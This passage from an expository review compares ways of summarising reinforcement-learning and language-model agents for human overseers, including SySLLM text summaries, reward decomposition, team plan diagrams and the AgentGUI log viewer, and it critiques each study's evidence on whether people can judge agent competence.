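Admoni and colleagues chose the middle of the ranking because versions near the average contain general statements, while those further away contain more specific details. This rule could also discard a version because it mentions an unusual failure that the other nine leave out.

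They used GPT-4 Turbo, an old model by now, so newer ones may well write better summaries. Most of the agents played MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles. In one puzzle, Unlock, the agent has 70 steps to fetch a key and open a door. A "goal-directed" agent with a wide view succeeded in 93% of test games, a "short-sighted" one that saw only a 3-by-3 area succeeded in 77%, and one that acted at random never succeeded. Two further agents played Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft.

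### Comparing the text with what experts saw

To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. For each agent, three experts watched about two minutes of play and wrote summaries of their own, following much the same instructions as the model. The researchers then broke every summary into separate points and calculated two scores:

- **Recall** is the share of an expert's points that also appear in SySLLM's summary.
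- **Precision** is the share of SySLLM's points that the expert had also made or, when asked, agreed with.

A partial match counted as half. Recall and precision both averaged 0.84 over the eight agents tested, with recall ranging from 0.69 to 0.93 and precision from 0.77 to 0.93.

Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model made few unsupported claims. All three experts rejected one claim, that an agent frequently checked for walls in its path and in adjacent squares. But a summary with twelve points could reach a precision of about 0.84 with two entirely unsupported points, and users could not tell which two. The experts had also seen only two minutes of play, so they could confirm that a claim fitted what they had watched, but not that it held over all the recorded games.

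The full summary of the goal-directed agent, which Admoni and colleagues include as an example, contains mistakes that are easy to check. It refers to 70 episodes, although the researchers recorded 50. The model may have picked up the number from the limit of 70 steps. The model also wrote that there was "no evidence of the agent being stuck". That is unlikely if the agent failed in 7% of games, because 50 games would then include no failures only about 3% of the time, and in a puzzle with no hazards a failure means that the agent ran out of steps. However, the 93% success rate is an average over three training runs, so this particular agent may have been better. The summary also omits the success rates that the instructions required, and gives the average number of steps only for successful games.

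The model's summary of the random Crafter agent described its behaviour as predictable. This is true only in the sense that the agent always did badly, because nobody could predict the next move of an agent that picks its actions at random. Yet the experts gave this summary the highest precision of any, 0.93.

### Preference and accuracy

Admoni and colleagues then recruited 200 people through the survey platform Prolific and analysed the answers of 192. Each person watched two minutes of full games by the goal-directed or short-sighted agent, then rated a SySLLM summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of the same agent. They rated the text higher on all eight scales, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% preferred it overall. The average preference rating was 5.97, where 4 meant no preference and 7 the strongest preference for the text.

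In the other task, participants received either text or video summaries and matched each one to the correct agent among three short videos. Both groups did better than guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. The odds ratios between the groups were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so the text group did worse than the video group for at least one agent. Admoni and colleagues describe text as equal or better at this task, but these figures don't support "better". People who read text summaries of the short-sighted agent were significantly more confident than those who watched videos (p = 0.0008), but not significantly more accurate.

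So the study shows that people like the text, but not that they learn more from it. Some of their reasons are worrying. One participant had noticed the agent making odd turns and liked the text because "the summary explains why". Another thought the text revealed the "code" that the agent was using. But SySLLM works from a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards, without access to its Q-values or network, so any reason it offers is the language model's guess. Viewers may take that guess as the real reason, whereas with only the clip they would at least know that they couldn't explain the turn.

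Neither task tested whether people could judge an agent's skill. A person can match a summary to the right one of three very different agents without knowing whether that agent succeeds 77% or 93% of the time.

### What a generalisation leaves out

A written summary can cover far more play than five clips, but it is likely to leave out rare behaviour, partly because the behaviour may not be in the recording at all. If an agent does something dangerous in 1% of games, there is a 61% chance that 50 recorded games will not show it. For Crafter, Admoni and colleagues recorded five games per agent, so something that happens in 10% of games would be missing 59% of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in the user study came from 300 games, which would miss the 1% behaviour 5% of the time. The algorithm would still have to rate the moment as important to include it in a video.

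The model may also omit an event that is in the recording. The final Crafter prompt is for patterns that are consistent across episodes, so it does not cover an accident that happens in one game out of five. Admoni and colleagues acknowledge that the model may miss rare behaviours because it can process only a limited amount of text at once.

General wording can hide even fairly common failures. One agent had to open a red door before a blue one, and succeeded in 88% of test games. The points Admoni and colleagues quote from its summary describe it as successfully using the doors in the right order, but don't mention that it failed in about one game in eight. "Usually" and "consistently" could each describe a success rate of 88% or 99.9%, and the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to supervise the agent.

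Admoni and colleagues suggest pairing each written claim with clips from the recording as evidence, which would let a reader check some of the claims. But if the system picked only clips that fit a claim, the claim would look better supported than it is. A fairer version would include the exceptions and state how many there were.

### Showing which reward drove a choice

A more reliable way to explain an agent's choices is to build the explanation into the agent. In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward and chooses its action by the sum:

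Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where c runs over the types of reward. At the junction in the running example, where Pac-Man had a Q-value of 900 for going right and 150 for going left, the parts might be (again with invented numbers):

| Action | Ordinary pellets | Power pellets | Edible ghosts | Dying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | 100 | 650 | −50 | 900 |
| Left | 250 | 0 | 0 | −100 | 150 |

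A clip shows only that Pac-Man turns right. The parts show that it does so mainly because it expects to eat ghosts afterwards.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* combined such values, shown as bars, with HIGHLIGHTS. In two experiments, people saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS or sampled at random from the agent's play, with or without the bars. They then decided which of two rewards the agent prioritised, such as speed or driving in the right-hand lane, or whether it was indifferent between them. After exclusions, 127 people judged driving agents and 159 judged Pac-Man agents.

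The bars improved accuracy in both experiments, very clearly in Pac-Man (p < 0.001). Without bars, choosing states by HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pac-Man (p = 0.002). With bars, it made no significant difference overall in either game. This is some evidence that when people have an explanation, it matters less which moments they see.

The researchers argue that HIGHLIGHTS still helped when an agent's preferences were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People shown bars with HIGHLIGHTS states identified the stronger preference 55% of the time, compared with 44% for people shown bars with random states. For a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred hunting ghosts to eating ordinary pellets, the figures were 31% and 20%. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time, so neither group did better than chance on the Pac-Man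 question.

The study also paired the bars with still images rather than clips, because the bars change from state to state and take time to read. Participants who didn't see the bars watched short videos. The bars helped even though the people who saw them lost the motion and context of a video. The researchers concede that the bars may have suited the task too well, since they display the preferences that people had to identify.

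An agent's preferences are also different from its competence. It can attach great weight to not crashing and still crash often, because the bars show what it expects and not what happens. If a poorly trained agent overestimates how well it will do, its bars will show that overestimate. In the driving experiment, people who saw bars were right more often than those who didn't, but they were no more confident or satisfied.

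### Figures collected from the agent's play

HIGHLIGHTS-VIS adds data about how the agent plays. In *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, Pierson trained eight Ms. Pac-Man agents and changed HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to also collect a broad range of data about how the agents interacted with the game. Pierson, Arendt and colleagues followed this with a journal article, *Comparing explanations in RL* (2024).

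In the user study, 232 people received a video summary, an explanation built from the collected data, or a combination. Each person predicted two agents' next moves, identified the regions that mattered to the agents and the risks they faced, and assessed their overall capabilities. The explanations built from data led to more correct answers about the agents and their strategies.

Pierson's study comes closer to the problem of misjudged competence than the SySLLM or reward studies, because people had to assess what the agents could do. But its main result covers several kinds of question, and a table of data could help people identify dangerous regions without improving their view of the agent's ability. Pierson also found that the more helpful explanation depended on the context, and that people's trust in an assessment did not directly track how well they did. The finding about trust fits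 the weak link between confidence and accuracy in the clip experiments.

### Teams of agents

Summaries of a team have to show how the agents' behaviour fits together. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, studied teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings. One example is a team of robots that rescue victims and fight fires.

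The method draws a diagram of each recorded run. It goes through each robot's list of completed tasks, adds a box for each new task, and labels the box with the names of all the robots that worked on it. It draws an arrow from each task to the one that the same robot did next, then deletes arrows that add no information. Suppose robot 1 clears a doorway and then helps to lift a victim, while robot 2 puts out a fire and then helps with the same victim. The diagram has arrows from the doorway and the fire to the victim, but none between the doorway and the fire, because the robots' task lists don't show which came first.

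The simpler alternative is to summarise each robot separately and highlight its most likely sequence of tasks. Boggess and colleagues point out that this can mislead, because the separate sequences may not add up to what the team most often does. The following invented example shows how far wrong it can go:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fights the fire | Rescues the victim | 40% |
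| Rescues the victim | Fights the fire | 35% |
| Clears the doorway | Fights the fire | 25% |

Robot 1's most likely task is fighting the fire, at 40%, and so is Robot 2's, at 60%. Each summary is correct on its own, but a viewer who saw them side by side would conclude that both robots usually fight the fire and nobody rescues the victim. That combination never happens, and the team rescues the victim in 75% of runs, so the viewer would underestimate the team.

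Boggess and colleagues compared their team summaries with separate graphs for each robot in a test with 20 people recruited through university mailing lists, all of whom used both. The team summaries listed which robots did which tasks, the rules about task order, and the three most common team plans in 100 runs with how often each occurred. The separate graphs also gave probabilities. People answered an average of 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the team summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs (p ≤ 0.01). They rated the team summaries as slightly more complete, but not significantly better on understanding, trust or the other four scales.

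The study suggests that frequencies of whole plans are more useful than separate frequencies for each robot. Boggess and colleagues think the separate graphs may have misled people in the way described above, but they didn't test this directly. Both kinds of summary included frequencies, so the study doesn't show what adding them achieves. The questions covered who could do a task, who was most likely to do it, and which task had to come first, but not how well the team performed.

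Showing the most common plans also becomes less useful as behaviour gets more varied. In the largest rescue task, with nine robots and seven tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so showing three of them would cover 3% of the runs.

Boggess and colleagues also generate written answers to questions such as when particular robots do a task. The answers use "must" for conditions that the diagrams establish and "may" for those whose order is uncertain. This is a fixed rule, unlike SySLLM's choice of words. In a second study, 21 people made more accurate predictions with these answers than with ones that combined separate explanations for each robot (p ≤ 0.01 for every type of question). But the answers can be very long. For a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the method found 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

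### Language-model agents with long work logs

Agents built on language models can work for hours on jobs such as writing software, and leave a log of their reasoning, commands and files. Such a long log creates the same problem as 10,000 steps of Pac-Man. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) sort earlier tools for these agents into those that help people view and diagnose logs and those that let people redirect an agent. Their own tool does both. It shows a colour-coded feed of the agent's actions, a timeline of how long each part took, the files the agent produced and the commands it ran.

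Eight people used AgentGUI for one log and an existing dashboard for another. The logs came from an agent doing two research tasks: training a program to classify medical images, and improving the instructions given to a model that answers medical questions. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each log, such as how the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard (p = 0.023), and got 93% right compared with 80% (p = 0.031).

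The study had only eight participants, but each used both tools, and the gain in speed was large. It measured how well people find facts in a log. All the answers were in the log, and people knew from the quiz where to look. Judging competence, however, means predicting what the agent will do on tasks that aren't in the log. Someone could answer every question about one run correctly after seeing the agent succeed or fail only once.

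Better access to a log might still improve judgements of competence, for example by showing that the agent reached the right answer by luck. It might also make people overconfident. To find out, researchers could give people summaries of several runs, ask how often the agent would succeed on new tasks of the same kind, and compare their answers with the agent's measured success rate.

AgentGUI also has an automated "manager" that could distort such judgements. The manager is another language model, which checks the agent's work against the task and sends the agent back if something is missing. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a task with 15 required files. One check raised a small agent's completion rate from 44% to 78%, and a larger agent's from 92% to 98%. A user who sees only the finished work would judge the agent and manager together correctly, but would greatly overestimate the small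 agent's performance alone. The scoring counted only whether the files were there, not whether their contents were correct.
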